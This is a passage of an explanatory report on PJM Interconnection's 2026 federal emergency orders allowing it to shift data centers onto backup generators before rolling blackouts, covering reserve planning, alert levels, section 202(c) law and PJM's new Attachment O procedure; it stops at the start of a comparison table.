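# PJM's July 2026 approval to curtail data centers and other large loads as a last resort

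## How PJM handles a power shortage and where data centers come in

On June 30, 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorized PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, to move data centers and other very large electricity customers from grid power to their own backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts. PJM warned on July 2 and 3, during a record heat wave, that it might do this, but it never gave the instruction.

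PJM runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market for about 67 million people, from New Jersey to parts of Illinois and North Carolina. Its operators have to keep electricity supply equal to demand at every moment, mainly by telling power plants to produce more or less. According to PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026), the grid has 88,417 miles of transmission lines. Utilities and generating companies, not PJM, own the lines and power plants, but as PJM members they have to follow its directives in an emergency.

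PJM cannot directly disconnect a data center from the grid because the power arrives over a utility's wires. According to the June 2026 edition of PJM's emergency operations manual (PJM, 2026), a PJM dispatcher broadcasts a message to the transmission owners, the utilities that own the high-voltage lines. They notify the data center through the distribution companies, which own the local wires, and the companies that supply the power. If the data center is to switch to backup generators, PJM allows 15 minutes from its broadcast until the data center is running on its own power.

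### Reserves and the summer 2026 outlook

Grid operators plan for peak demand, the highest level that consumption reaches in a season. They need more capacity than the expected peak because forecasts are sometimes wrong and some plants break down without notice, which the industry calls a forced outage. This spare capacity is called the reserve.

PJM keeps several kinds of reserve, which differ in how fast they can respond. Primary reserve has to be available within ten minutes, and there must be at least enough of it to replace the largest single source of power that could fail. For summer 2026 PJM put the requirement at 3,500 megawatts (MW). It also schedules a larger reserve a day ahead, available within 30 minutes, and sizes it with a short formula:

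reserve = forecast peak demand × (forecast error + forced outage rate)

PJM calculates both terms in the brackets from the previous three years. It counts only the forecasts that were too low, because those leave it short. It counts only the breakdowns that plant owners reported after 6 p.m. the evening before, because it has already planned around those reported earlier. The day-ahead requirement for summer 2026 was 7,400 MW.

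In May 2026 PJM had about 180,200 MW of generating capacity, nearly 24,000 MW more than its forecast summer peak of about 156,400 MW, but much of that surplus could not be counted on. In *Operations Assessment Task Force 2026 Summer Study* (2026), PJM engineer Akash Patel subtracted 12,800 MW for plants likely to be out of service and about 1,500 MW for power already promised to neighboring grids. That left 165,900 MW, and the remaining margin of 9,500 MW over the forecast peak was still enough to cover the day-ahead reserve.

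PJM also planned for an extreme case of about 169,100 MW, a level of demand with a one-in-ten likelihood, S&P Global reported. That would have broken the record of 165,563 MW, which ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization, dates to August 2, 2006. The available plants would fall 3,200 MW short of demand before PJM had set aside any reserve. PJM planned to cover the shortfall with demand response, about 7,800 MW of reductions from customers it pays in advance to cut their grid use when it calls. Patel then calculated what would happen if the extreme peak came with little sun and no wind, with a major failure in the gas supply to power plants, or with both. The figures below are in megawatts, and the fourth column shows the demand response PJM would need to serve everyone and still hold its 3,500 MW of primary reserve.

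| Case | Generation available | Peak demand | Demand response needed | Missing after using all 7,800 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 165,900 | 156,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme peak | 165,900 | 169,100 | 6,700 | 0 |
| Extreme peak, little sun, no wind | 162,000 | 169,100 | 10,600 | 2,800 |
| Extreme peak, gas failure | 161,200 | 169,100 | 11,400 | 3,600 |
| Extreme peak, all of these | 157,300 | 169,100 | 15,300 | 7,500 |

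For the bottom three rows, Patel listed the remaining options: running plants at their emergency maximum, buying emergency power from neighboring grids if they have any, and then going further into the emergency procedures. PJM had relied on neighboring grids before, but a heat wave wide enough to cause an extreme peak in 13 states may well strain those grids too.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards for the continent's grids, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Wright quoted its figures in the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), the July 3 extension of his approval. NERC expected PJM to have a reserve margin of 26% in summer 2026, well above the standard 18.6% reported by the radio station WDAD (2026). After accounting for higher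 demand, breakdowns and reduced plant output in extreme conditions, NERC put the margin at 3.8%.

Data centers are the main reason the margin has been tightening. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, capacity grew by 1,000 MW while the forecast peak grew by 2,400 MW, according to a PJM (2026) briefing for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. Michael Bryson, PJM's senior vice president for operations, attributed the tightening to data centers adding demand faster than new power plants were being built. NERC also listed data centers first among the causes, ahead of electrification and manufacturing. The long-range forecasts have changed even more. According to the American Public Power Association, a utility trade group, PJM expected in 2021 that its summer peak would grow by 0.3% a year over the following decade, and in 2026 it expected 3.6%. Over ten years, those rates compound to total growth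 of 3% and more than 40%, respectively.

### The three alert levels

When power runs short, grid operators across North America use a common scale, the Energy Emergency Alert (EEA), which NERC defines in its reliability standard EOP-011-4. Only a region's reliability coordinator can declare an alert, and in PJM's region the coordinator is PJM.

At EEA 1 the operator has committed every resource it has and is worried about keeping its reserves. PJM normally declares this level a day ahead, along with an alert that prompts plant and line owners to put off maintenance and risky tests. At EEA 2 the operator tries to reduce customers' demand through emergency demand response, public appeals to save electricity or a slight lowering of the voltage. EEA 3 means that the operator can no longer hold its minimum reserves, and that cutting off ordinary customers is imminent or under way. These cuts,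 known as load shedding, are usually rolling blackouts. An operator can go straight to EEA 3 if a large plant or line fails without warning.

Under the standard, before an operator asks for EEA 3, it must have every generating unit online that can start in time and must have called on demand response as far as its contracts allow. PJM's manual sets out ten steps for doing this, which dispatchers can reorder or skip as conditions require. The steps begin with demand response. In later steps, PJM runs power plants above their normal limits and buys emergency power, and utilities turn off the lights in their own offices. In Step 7, the Deploy All Resources Action, PJM instructs every generator to start and every demand response customer to cut back at once.

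At step 8, PJM warns that load shedding may follow and declares EEA 3. Step 9 is a 5% voltage reduction, which lowered demand by only 0.7% in PJM's recent tests, or roughly 1,100 MW on a day with a 160,000 MW peak. At step 10, utilities have five minutes to cut off as many customers as PJM has ordered. Their plans must account for facilities such as hospitals, police stations and water treatment plants, and utilities rotate the outages among neighborhoods where they can.

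PJM turns to backup generators between steps 7 and 8. By then it has used all its available power plants and paid demand reductions, and the only other way to cut demand by thousands of megawatts is to black out customers.

### How demand response works

Customers join demand response voluntarily, usually through a broker that PJM calls a curtailment service provider. PJM's fact sheet *Demand Response* (2026) describes the terms. The broker combines the reductions its customers can make and commits them to PJM up to three years ahead. PJM pays for the commitment whether or not it needs the reduction, and the broker and the customer divide the money. When PJM calls, committed participants must cut back within 30, 60 or 120 minutes, depending on the contract, or face a heavy financial penalty. PJM calls these committed reductions "load management". It also runs a looser program in which customers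 offer reductions on days when the price is attractive.

Load management has two parts, which differ by type of resource and not simply by the size or severity of the cut. In *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*, Baker (2026) defined emergency demand response for PJM's members as on-site generators with permits that let them run only once PJM has declared EEA 2. Pre-emergency demand response is everything else, such as a factory that stops a production line or a site with a generator whose permit is less strict. About 97% of the 7,800 MW for summer 2026 was pre-emergency, which leaves only some 230 MW in the emergency part. PJM can call the pre-emergency part without declaring EEA 2. When it calls the emergency part, it also declares EEA 2, which allows those generators to start.

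Some of the diesel engines in PJM's region already run under contract to support the grid. In its 2024 report on distributed energy resources, PJM found that diesel made up 73% of the on-site generation in its demand response programs and natural gas most of the rest. Under PJM's *Demand Response Behind the Meter Generation (BTMG) and Environmental Permit Requirements* (2016), a participant may use a generator only as its permits allow, even in a crisis, and must still pay the penalty if a permit problem keeps the engine off.

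A data center can earn money by enrolling its generators in demand response. If it has not enrolled, the program does not require it to use less grid power, however bad the shortage gets. Wright's approval covered data centers whether or not they had enrolled, with exceptions for generators that serve critical sites such as hospitals and 911 call centers.

### Backup power at a data center

According to the generator maker Rehlko, a large data center protects itself against a power failure with an uninterruptible power supply and backup generators. The uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, takes over the instant the grid supply fails. The batteries only have to last until the generators have started and can power the site. Most of these generators burn diesel. The engineering text *Diesel Generators* puts diesel's share of the backup generators that data centers deployed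 in 2024 at over 74%.

When a data center switches to this equipment, its computers keep working. For PJM, "curtailing" a data center in an emergency therefore means taking it off grid power, not shutting it down. If a site that draws 100 MW switches, demand on the grid falls by 100 MW, which helps about as much as starting a 100 MW power plant. The generators do not need a connection that can send power to the grid.

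The engines sit idle most of the time because grid failures are rare and air pollution rules limit their use. Outside of grid failures, operators mainly run them for tests, every two weeks to every month according to EUDCA, the European data center trade association. Federal rules let certain classes of engine run for unlimited hours in an emergency but only 100 hours a year otherwise, as the law firm Sidley explained in *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025).

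Whether a data center can legally run its backup engines during a power shortage depends largely on what counts as an emergency. According to *Backup Power Systems*, a guide from the electrical manufacturers' trade association NEMA, the Environmental Protection Agency's definition of emergency use covers outages of the normal utility supply, plus limited running for tests and maintenance. If the grid is close to failing on a hot afternoon but still delivering power, a data center has had no outage, so its owner has little reason to start the engines and would take some legal risk by doing so. The agency loosened its reading somewhat in May 2025, when it announced that certain engines could run for up to 50 hours a year in non-emergency conditions (EPA, 2025).

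In the July 3 extension, Wright wrote that "tens of gigawatts" of backup generation (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW) had remained "largely untapped". He gave no separate figure for PJM's region, and his total gives little indication of how much of that capacity could take over within 15 minutes of a broadcast. Still, even a few gigawatts would have filled the gap in two of Patel's three worst cases.

### What section 202(c) allows

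The approval rests on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935. The Energy Secretary has held this authority since 1977. The Secretary can order temporary changes in how companies generate, deliver and transmit electricity during wartime or in an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this discretion as broad enough to cover almost any temporary change to the operation of the US electricity system.

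Since 2015, an emergency order under the section has also in effect waived any federal, state or local environmental law that following the order would break. This waiver is the important part of the law for a diesel generator with a strict permit. An order that conflicts with an environmental law can last at most 90 days at a time, though the Secretary can renew it. It may apply only during the hours the emergency requires, and the Secretary must keep environmental harm as small as practicable.

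From 2000 through October 1, 2026, the Energy Department used the power in response to 39 events, 23 of them weather-related. The shortest order the Congressional Research Service found was in September 2023. The department let one coal unit and 16 gas units in Texas exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two hot days if the grid needed them. At the other extreme, it kept two coal units in Virginia available from June 2017 to March 2019 while a utility built a transmission line. Under the department's 1981 regulations, utilities should not treat emergency orders as a substitute for planning ahead.

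The extent of the department's power is disputed. In 2025 and 2026 the department used it repeatedly to stop old power plants from retiring, apparently without a request from the grid operators concerned. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, threw out one of those orders, for a coal plant in Michigan. The judges held that the law covers risks to the grid that need an immediate response from the department, and that planned retirements are a matter for state regulators. PJM's July approval looks safer under that test because PJM had requested it to deal with a few days of extreme heat.

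Unlike older emergency orders, this one covered backup generators, which typically belong to electricity customers who bought them for their own protection. Orders between 2000 and 2024 either directed particular generators to run or temporarily connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. The Congressional Research Service calls the use of backup generators under section 202(c) "seemingly novel".

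## January to June 2026: the first federal orders and PJM's procedure for using them

Wright first raised the idea publicly in December 2025. "We have 35 gigawatts of backup generators that are just sitting there today," he said, blaming air pollution rules for keeping them off, according to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached the eastern United States, he made an offer to the country's grid operators in a Department of Energy letter, *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (2026).

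An operator that expected an emergency could ask for a section 202(c) order, "even merely by phone call". Wright would review the facts and, if he agreed, authorize the operator to order the use of backup generators. Operators would first have to use every available power plant and all their demand response. The generators were to be a last resort before EEA 3, the alert level at which blackouts are imminent or under way. Wright thought it inappropriate to make hospitals or military bases run their generators early in an emergency, and he left operators to work out with the sites in their areas which ones should run their generators first.

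It was unclear how much power this could free up. Wright's 35 GW was a national figure. Analysts at the research firm Capstone estimated only about 9 GW from federal data, including generators owned by utilities and power producers, Utility Dive reported in late January. They added that some of this capacity was already in demand response programs, and a data center that has already switched to its generators for demand response cannot reduce its grid demand again by the same means.

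### The January orders

Wright issued the first order on the evening of January 24, to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* was set to expire on January 27. On January 26 he issued two more orders, less than two hours apart, for PJM and for two Duke Energy utilities in the Carolinas. The Duke order, the department's *Order No. 202-26-07*, initially ran to January 30. All three orders have nearly identical terms. According to the Center for Progressive Reform (2026), a policy research group, the department had never issued such an order before 2026.

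PJM had asked for its order that same day. In *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, Bryson (2026) told Wright that PJM expected demand of about 147,000 MW the next morning and more than 140,000 MW for several days. PJM's winter record was 143,700 MW. Malik (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* that the wholesale price of power for Tuesday morning had jumped 241% to more than $2,300 per megawatt-hour. A separate order from the day before already allowed PJM to run ordinary power plants beyond their permit limits.

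Bryson asked for authority over data centers that the department had specifically identified as having backup generation. Wright granted broader authority in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, which covered backup equipment, including batteries, at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. The order listed no sites and set no minimum size, so PJM and the utilities had to find out who had generators. Three days later, PJM's spokesman, Jeffery Shields, told Utility Dive that PJM was still working out which customers had generators, how fast they could switch over and how they were connected.

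Under the order, PJM and its transmission owners could direct these generators to run just before or during EEA 3, and the generators' owners had to comply. Wright exempted equipment that serves a critical need, including defense sites, first responders, air traffic control, hospitals, 911 call centers, water and wastewater plants, gas pipelines and "other similar facilities". PJM had a day to send the department a list of every generator it had directed to run. The generators' owners still had to monitor and record emissions as far as feasible, and to pay any emission fees.

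The order did not say whether emergency running would count toward the limits in a generator's permit. Many permits limit emissions or running hours over a rolling 12 months, so if emergency hours counted, an engine that ran for two days in January would have two days less for the rest of the year. NRG Energy, which owns power plants in PJM's region, asked the Department of Energy about this on January 30. Wright confirmed in the department's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026), dated February 4, that emissions, hours and fuel burned to comply with an emergency order do not count. NRG had asked about power plants, but Wright applied the answer to the backup generator orders too. PJM's order had expired by then, so the ruling was useful mainly as a guide to any later order.

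The order was originally due to expire at 11:59 p.m. on January 31. On January 29 the department extended it to 11:59 p.m. on February 2, according to its docket page, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM never used the order. In a review that the Delaware newspaper Cape Gazette (2026) quoted, PJM described the last week of January as warmer than it had expected, and school and office closings also lowered demand. Even so, demand on January 29 and 30 ranked among PJM's ten highest winter peaks. In Florida, by contrast, backup generation ran in February under three other emergency orders, the American Public Power Association reported.

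### PJM's notice of January 29

While the order was in force, PJM explained it to data centers, utilities and state regulators in its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026). "Behind the meter" refers to equipment on the customer's side of the electricity meter.

Utilities, rather than PJM, would contact the data centers. The transmission owners wanted the messages to go through the account representatives who already dealt with each large customer, so PJM told data centers to ask their own utility how the order would work in their area. A data center that had switched to its generators would have to coordinate its return to grid power.

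PJM described the trigger as "very discrete and narrow". PJM would already have to be in EEA 2, with all its power plants and demand response in use. But it warned that a grid low on capacity can go from EEA 2 to EEA 3 quickly once demand response is running. It advised data centers to watch the alerts on its app or website. A site that waited for a phone call before preparing its engines might have little time.

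PJM and outside analysts disagreed about how binding the order was. PJM told data centers that the order was mandatory, although any exemption for critical needs would depend on the facts of each site. Capstone told its clients that grid operators could not dispatch these generators or offer payment beyond existing demand response. It called the orders a political tactic to look better prepared than in earlier storms. PJM had the stronger legal argument, since Wright had written that the order "requires the operation" of the generators. Capstone's practical objection also had merit, because PJM did not yet know who had generators and depended on utilities that answer to state regulators. PJM wrote in the notice that it expected to need more coordination with the states.

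The notice came with a two-page draft procedure dated January 27. The draft added two steps to PJM's emergency manual after step 7, in which PJM calls on every remaining resource. In step 7.1, PJM would warn transmission owners that it might need backup generators, and in step 7.2, it would instruct them to have the generators used. The draft set no deadline for data centers to switch to backup generators.

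### The May heat wave

In mid-May 2026, an early heat wave arrived while plant owners were doing maintenance, much of which they schedule for spring, between the winter and summer peaks. On May 17, Bryson sent Wright another request. PJM expected 40,400 MW of generation, more than a fifth of its total capacity, to be out of service on May 18, and demand to be about 135,000 MW that evening. It forecast less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak, too little to meet its day-ahead reserve requirement, and had already declared EEA 1.

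The shortage was worst around Baltimore, Washington and the territory of Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Once the power lines into that area were full, it could not draw on spare power elsewhere in PJM's region. Bryson therefore asked for an order covering local emergencies and overloaded lines as well as region-wide shortages.

He also made a new request: that the order "expressly allow" utilities to disconnect data centers from the grid. The sites would then switch to backup power automatically, without anyone there having to decide. This puts more of the risk on the data center's operator, because if the generators fail to start, the computers lose power when the batteries run out.

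Wright granted an order the next day, but without that clause. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) authorized PJM to "call upon" transmission owners and distribution companies to implement the order "as needed". A utility could read this as permission to disconnect a customer, but it is much vaguer than what Bryson had asked for. Most of the other terms repeated January's, though the order omitted the sentence about owners still having to pay emission fees. It was in force from May 18 through May 20.

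PJM got through the three days by other means, which its senior manager for dispatch listed in a review, *Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026). PJM and the utilities recalled power plants and lines from maintenance or postponed that maintenance. PJM also called on about 710 MW of pre-emergency demand response in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas, and another 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio, where line outages had caused congestion. Utility Dive reported that PJM also made the May 18 call because some generators can run for only a limited time, and it wanted to save their hours for the hotter days ahead.

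Demand peaked at 136,222 MW at 5 p.m. on May 19, the second-highest May peak in more than a decade, and thunderstorms ended the heat the following afternoon. Dajewski told members that PJM would have had to use the order if it had lost a large generator or line critical to the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas. In January, by contrast, PJM had said it did not expect to need the generators.

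### How PJM made the procedure permanent

The January draft had expired with the order it was written for, and utilities wanted clear directions before another order arrived. PJM had started discussing a lasting version with them during Winter Storm Fern and returned to it in meetings from April to June. These discussions led to Attachment O, "Emergency Use of Back-up Generators", part of revision 98 of Manual 13, PJM's emergency operations manual. PJM's Operating Committee endorsed the revision on June 4, and the Markets and Reliability Committee endorsed it on June 24. Drafts listed an effective date of July 23, but PJM put the revision into effect as soon as the second committee endorsed it.

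Attachment O applies only if PJM has requested a section 202(c) order and the department has granted one. It therefore does not give PJM a permanent power over data centers, and PJM (2026) told members that it was "not a standing Emergency Procedure".

The same revision created a Capacity Advisory, which PJM can issue up to five days before a likely shortage. PJM's older early warnings depended on the temperature forecast. Dajewski (2026), in *Manual 13, Emergency Operations Revision 98*, explained that PJM had seen shortages on days not hot or cold enough to trigger those warnings, and that it expected more such shortages as demand grew faster than new power plants could connect.

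### The steps in a region-wide shortage

The final text of the manual, which PJM published in June, has separate instructions for PJM and for its members. Put together, they run as follows when the whole region is short of power:

1. The day before, PJM declares EEA 1 and notifies the Energy Department. It posts a notice on its emergency website that it may request an order, so that utilities can start talking to their large customers. The notice has to go up no later than PJM's alert that primary reserve may run short.
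2. When the department grants the order, PJM tells the transmission owners directly. Through the distribution companies and electricity suppliers, they advise large loads that they may have to run on backup generators.
3. On the day, PJM calls on demand response, appeals to the public to save power and declares EEA 2. It works through its other emergency steps up to the Deploy All Resources Action, and tells the department whether it expects to reach EEA 3.
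4. PJM issues an "Emergency Use of Backup Generators Warning", or Backup Generator Warning. This is a notice to the affected transmission owners that large loads may soon have to leave grid power, with the number of megawatts PJM expects to need. No data center has to switch yet.
5. The transmission owners report how many megawatts of large load could be running on backup generation within 15 minutes of an instruction. Through the distribution companies and suppliers, they tell the sites to get ready.
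6. PJM issues an "Emergency Use of Backup Generators Action", or Backup Generator Action. This is the instruction itself. PJM broadcasts it to the transmission owners with the number of megawatts to move, and the data centers have to be on their own power within 15 minutes of the broadcast.
7. When PJM cancels the emergency procedure, it coordinates with the transmission owners, and the distribution companies and suppliers tell the data centers when they can stop running their generators.

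PJM can combine steps if conditions get worse quickly. The 15-minute limit is hard to meet. Even the fastest demand response contracts give customers 30 minutes, and those customers have signed up and prepared for the call. The time utilities take to pass on PJM's message also reduces the time the data center has to respond.

At the same time as the Action, PJM declares EEA 3 and warns that it may cut off customers, without waiting to see how many data centers switch. If the generators provide enough relief, PJM can stop there. Otherwise it lowers the voltage and then begins load shedding. PJM uses the generators before lowering the voltage because it counts the power saved by a voltage reduction as part of its reserve. Lowering the voltage earlier would use up some of the reserve it was trying to protect.

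PJM divides the megawatts among utility territories, which it calls zones. Its control-room software calculates which zones have less generation than they need and each one's share of the shortage. In those zones, PJM uses every large load that can switch in time before it turns to zones with power to spare. In a June 1 training session, Dajewski compared this to the way PJM already divides up load shedding, which utilities practice regularly. In load shedding, however, a utility opens its own switches, while after a Backup Generator Action it has to message its customers and rely on them to act.

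### The steps for an overloaded line

Attachment O has a second set of instructions for when the region has enough power but the lines into one area cannot carry more, as happened in May. PJM follows a similar sequence: it alerts the affected zones the day before, calls on demand response there, uses its other local measures, and then issues the Warning and the Action with the same 15-minute limit.

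The choice of data centers is different, because what matters is how much each one adds to the flow on the overloaded line. Engineers express this as a distribution factor, the share of a change in demand at one place that shows up as a change in flow on a particular line:

relief on the line = demand moved to backup generation × distribution factor

If a site has a factor of 0.5, moving 60 MW to generators takes 30 MW off the line, compared with 6 MW at a factor of 0.1. Moving even a very large data center near Chicago to generators would barely reduce the flow on a line into northern Virginia.

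When conditions improve, PJM lets data centers back onto the grid in stages, because hundreds of megawatts of demand returning at once could overload the same line again.

PJM does not declare an EEA for these local problems. Under NERC's standard the alerts are for shortages of generation, and Dajewski explained that revision 98 removed them from all of PJM's procedures for overloaded lines. But in his January and May orders, Wright authorized PJM to use the generators before or during EEA 3, which PJM would not declare in a purely local emergency. PJM could answer that Wright explained "before declaring" EEA 3 in both orders as "before firm load interruption", meaning before utilities cut off ordinary customers, and that such cutoffs can happen in a local emergency too. Bryson had tried to settle the matter in May by asking for an authorization that explicitly named local emergencies. Wright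 mentioned the request in his order but did not change the wording of the authorization.

### What changed between January and June

PJM kept the basic design of a warning followed by an instruction, with utilities as go-betweens, and added most of the details a control room would need to carry it out.

| | Draft of January 27 | Procedure of June 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for data centers to switch | None given | 15 minutes from PJM's broadcast |
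| What PJM tells transmission owners | "Expected relief" | Megawatts of large load to move |
| Where PJM looks first | Not specified | Zones short of generation |
| Public notice before PJM requests an order | None | On PJM's website, normally the day before |
| When PJM declares EEA 3 in a regional shortage | After utilities report that they have tried to reach data centers | When it issues the Action |
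| Alerts for an overloaded line | EEA 1, 2 and 3 | No EEA |

The new timing of EEA 3 makes the procedure faster. Under the January draft, PJM would have waited for the utilities to report back before it warned of load shedding, so a few unanswered phone calls could have delayed the whole process. The June version lets utilities prepare for blackouts while the data centers are switching.

PJM's drafts that spring included passages under which utilities would have disconnected large loads themselves, either remotely or by sending staff to open the equipment by hand. Bryson had requested this power in May, but a marked-up copy that PJM prepared for the June 4 meeting shows the passages deleted. In the final version, utilities "support communication" to large loads so that the sites can do the switching themselves. PJM may have dropped the passages because Wright had not expressly granted the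 power, though data-center operators would also have had good reason to object to them.

### An illustration: a 60 MW data center

The following example is invented, including all its times and amounts. A data center draws 60 MW from the grid and has enough diesel generators to supply all of that power. It has not enrolled in demand response and does not serve a hospital or any other exempt user.

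On Wednesday afternoon PJM forecasts a shortage for Thursday, declares EEA 1 and posts a notice that it may request a federal order. The data center's account representative at the local distribution company calls to ask what the site could do. The manager says the site could move all 60 MW within 15 minutes, and has the staff check the fuel and test the engines. The Energy Department grants the order that evening.

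By 4:40 p.m. on Thursday, PJM has used its power plants and demand response but is still short of power. It issues a Backup Generator Warning for 1,200 MW: 800 MW in the data center's zone and 400 MW in another zone that is also short. The site stays on grid power. The transmission owners report that large loads could move 900 MW to backup generators in the first zone, including the site's 60 MW, but only 300 MW in the other.

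At 5:00 p.m. PJM issues the Action and declares EEA 3. The second zone is 100 MW below its share, and PJM uses the 100 MW left over in the first zone before turning to zones with a surplus, so every available data center in both zones has to switch. The distribution company contacts the site at 5:06, leaving nine minutes to make the switch. The staff start the engines and transfer the load, with the batteries covering any gap. By 5:14 the site draws nothing from the grid and its computers are still running. Nearby households notice nothing, as long as the other sites have delivered the remaining 1,140 MW.

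At 9:00 p.m. PJM cancels the procedure, and the distribution company tells the site it can return to grid power. On Friday PJM sends the department a list of the generators it directed to run, including this site's.

### What the procedure leaves unclear

If the manager had refused at 5:06, or half the engines had failed to start, PJM would have had no step in Attachment O to follow. A demand response customer that fails to cut back faces a heavy penalty under its contract with PJM, but a data center covered only by the federal order has no such contract, and Attachment O sets no penalty. The order makes running the generators compulsory, but any federal action against the owner would come long after that evening. The missing 60 MW would have had to come that night from other data centers, the voltage reduction or ordinary customers. To disconnect the site, a utility would need authority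 from outside PJM's manual, perhaps from its service contract or state rules.

The procedure is also unclear about which customers it covers. During the drafting, one utility told PJM that it could not tell which large loads to include, and proposed adding a table to the manual with a total for each transmission owner. PJM declined because the numbers would change with each event. It added a note that "data centers" and "large loads" mean the same thing until NERC approves a definition. But Wright's January and May orders also covered factories and other large commercial sites, and none of these documents set a minimum size, so a utility compiling its estimate in June had to decide for itself whether to include, for example, a factory with a 5 MW generator.

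The exemptions are also open to dispute. A hospital's own generators are clearly exempt, but a commercial data center that runs a hospital's records system alongside software for many other customers might claim that it serves a critical need too. PJM acknowledged in January that such cases depend on the facts, but Attachment O does not name anyone to decide them, and 15 minutes is too short to start the discussion. Utilities would have to settle these cases when they first contact the sites, before any Warning.

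PJM also did not specify how a transmission owner should choose among data centers when it needs only some of them, or how long a site might have to run its generators. The procedure includes no payment, although a site enrolled in demand response would be paid for running its diesel generators at the same time. Wright's orders mention that companies can seek to recover their costs through federally regulated rates, but do not explain how a data center would do so or which customers would pay.

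PJM's most basic problem was still its limited knowledge of where the generators were. Dajewski told members on June 1 that PJM was considering improvements to its tools, including its directory of small local power sources, to help it find backup generation at large loads. In the meantime, it would depend on whatever totals utilities could collect from customers in the hours before a shortage.

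## June 27 to 30: PJM's request and the Energy Secretary's order

PJM applied for the approval on Saturday, June 27, three days after its members endorsed the new emergency procedure. Bryson emailed the request to Wright and asked for a decision by noon on Tuesday, June 30. Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33* (2026) that day. It took effect at 11:59 p.m. and was due to expire at the same time on Friday, July 3, as PJM had requested.

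The decision was Wright's alone under section 202(c) (*Title 16—Conservation § 824a* in the U.S. Code), which lets the Energy Secretary act on his own initiative, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". It did not require him to consult state regulators or the data centers. He sent copies of the order to the utility commissions of all 13 states and Washington, DC, and to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid and wholesale power markets.

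### PJM's grounds

Bryson forecast peak demand of 159,563 MW for Wednesday, July 1, and about 162,860 MW for Thursday, July 2. He expected tight reserves on both days and thought PJM might not meet its day-ahead reserve requirement. In May, Patel had expected about 165,900 MW of generation to be available. At that level, Thursday's peak would leave about 3,000 MW before any demand response, compared with a requirement of 7,400 MW.

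Bryson wrote that Thursday could set an all-time record, but his forecast for that day was 2,700 MW below the 2006 record. He also expected demand on both Wednesday and Thursday to exceed the peaks of 2025, although Wright's order quotes NERC as putting the 2025 peak above 160,000 MW, which is higher than his forecast for Wednesday. Bryson warned that the forecasts were preliminary and could rise with the temperature. By July 1, PJM's forecast for the next day had reached 166,304 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). That exceeded both the 2006 record and the generation Patel had counted on.

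As in May, Bryson was most worried about the zones of the utilities BGE, Pepco and Dominion, which cover Baltimore, Washington and much of Virginia. Temperatures there could exceed 100°F. The whole region could run short of power, or the lines into those three zones could become overloaded.

On June 25, PJM had already told the owners of power plants and lines to have equipment back from maintenance by the start of June 29 where possible. Bryson promised that before turning to backup generators, PJM would use all its other tools except voltage reduction and the services that keep the grid's frequency steady from second to second.

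Wright accepted these grounds and found that an emergency existed from June 29 through July 3 because of shortages of electricity and generating facilities and an "abrupt, unexpected increase in demand" compared with earlier forecasts. Whether the increase was unexpected is debatable, since PJM had planned in May for an extreme peak of 169,100 MW, but a shortage of electricity alone is enough for an emergency finding under section 202(c).

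### What the order allowed and required

The operative part of the Department of Energy's order has ten clauses, lettered A to J. Clause A authorizes PJM, working with its transmission owners and distribution companies, to direct backup generation to operate as a last resort before or during EEA 3. This covers standby generators and batteries, whether or not they are synchronized with the grid. The order did not require PJM to use this authority.

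The owners of the generators had no such freedom. Clause B "requires the operation" of the resources described in clause A. Clause A makes their operation depend on PJM's direction, so owners had to run their generators only once PJM instructed them to. After the emergency, clause B allowed the sites time to shut down their generators in an orderly way.

Clause C exempts generators that serve a "critical reliability or backup need". As in January, the examples include hospitals, 911 call centers and water plants. They suggest that "backup need" has a much narrower meaning than its literal one, which would exempt every backup generator and so cancel the order. The exemption applies to individual generators, so a data center with separate engines for a 911 system could claim an exemption for those engines and still have to run the others.

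Clause F again gave PJM a day to list the generators it had directed to run, and the department could ask for more information, including about environmental effects. Under clause H, ordinary laws applied again once the order expired, and clause J required PJM to request any renewal before then.

#### Who would pay

Under Clause G, each affected party must file with FERC any changes to its tariff (the published rates and terms of its service) that it needs to carry out the order. Companies can also recover their costs through rates, as section 202(c) allows. This is useful to PJM and the utilities, which already have tariffs, but a data center that only buys electricity normally has none.

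A data center could also seek compensation under the statute. The parties to an emergency order first try to agree on terms. If they cannot, the Secretary can set "just and reasonable" terms after a hearing, including who should compensate whom. The hearing can take place before or after the order takes effect. Because this order lasted only three days, a data center would almost certainly have had to burn its fuel before arguing over who should pay for it.

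#### Why the generators do not count as capacity

Under clause I, a generator covered by the order is not a "capacity resource". In PJM's market, capacity resources are the power plants and demand reductions that PJM pays in advance to be available when it needs them. The clause prevents an owner from claiming these payments because of the order. It also prevents PJM from counting the generators toward the supply it must secure for future years, which would make the shortage look smaller without adding any power plants.

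The clause is less suited to a data center that had already committed its generators to demand response, because PJM counts those commitments as capacity. Wright probably did not intend to suspend existing contracts for three days, but clause I has no exception for them.

### What PJM asked for and what it received

Wright granted the main request and the dates, but he did not adopt several of the details.

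| What Bryson requested | What Wright's order provides |
|---|---|
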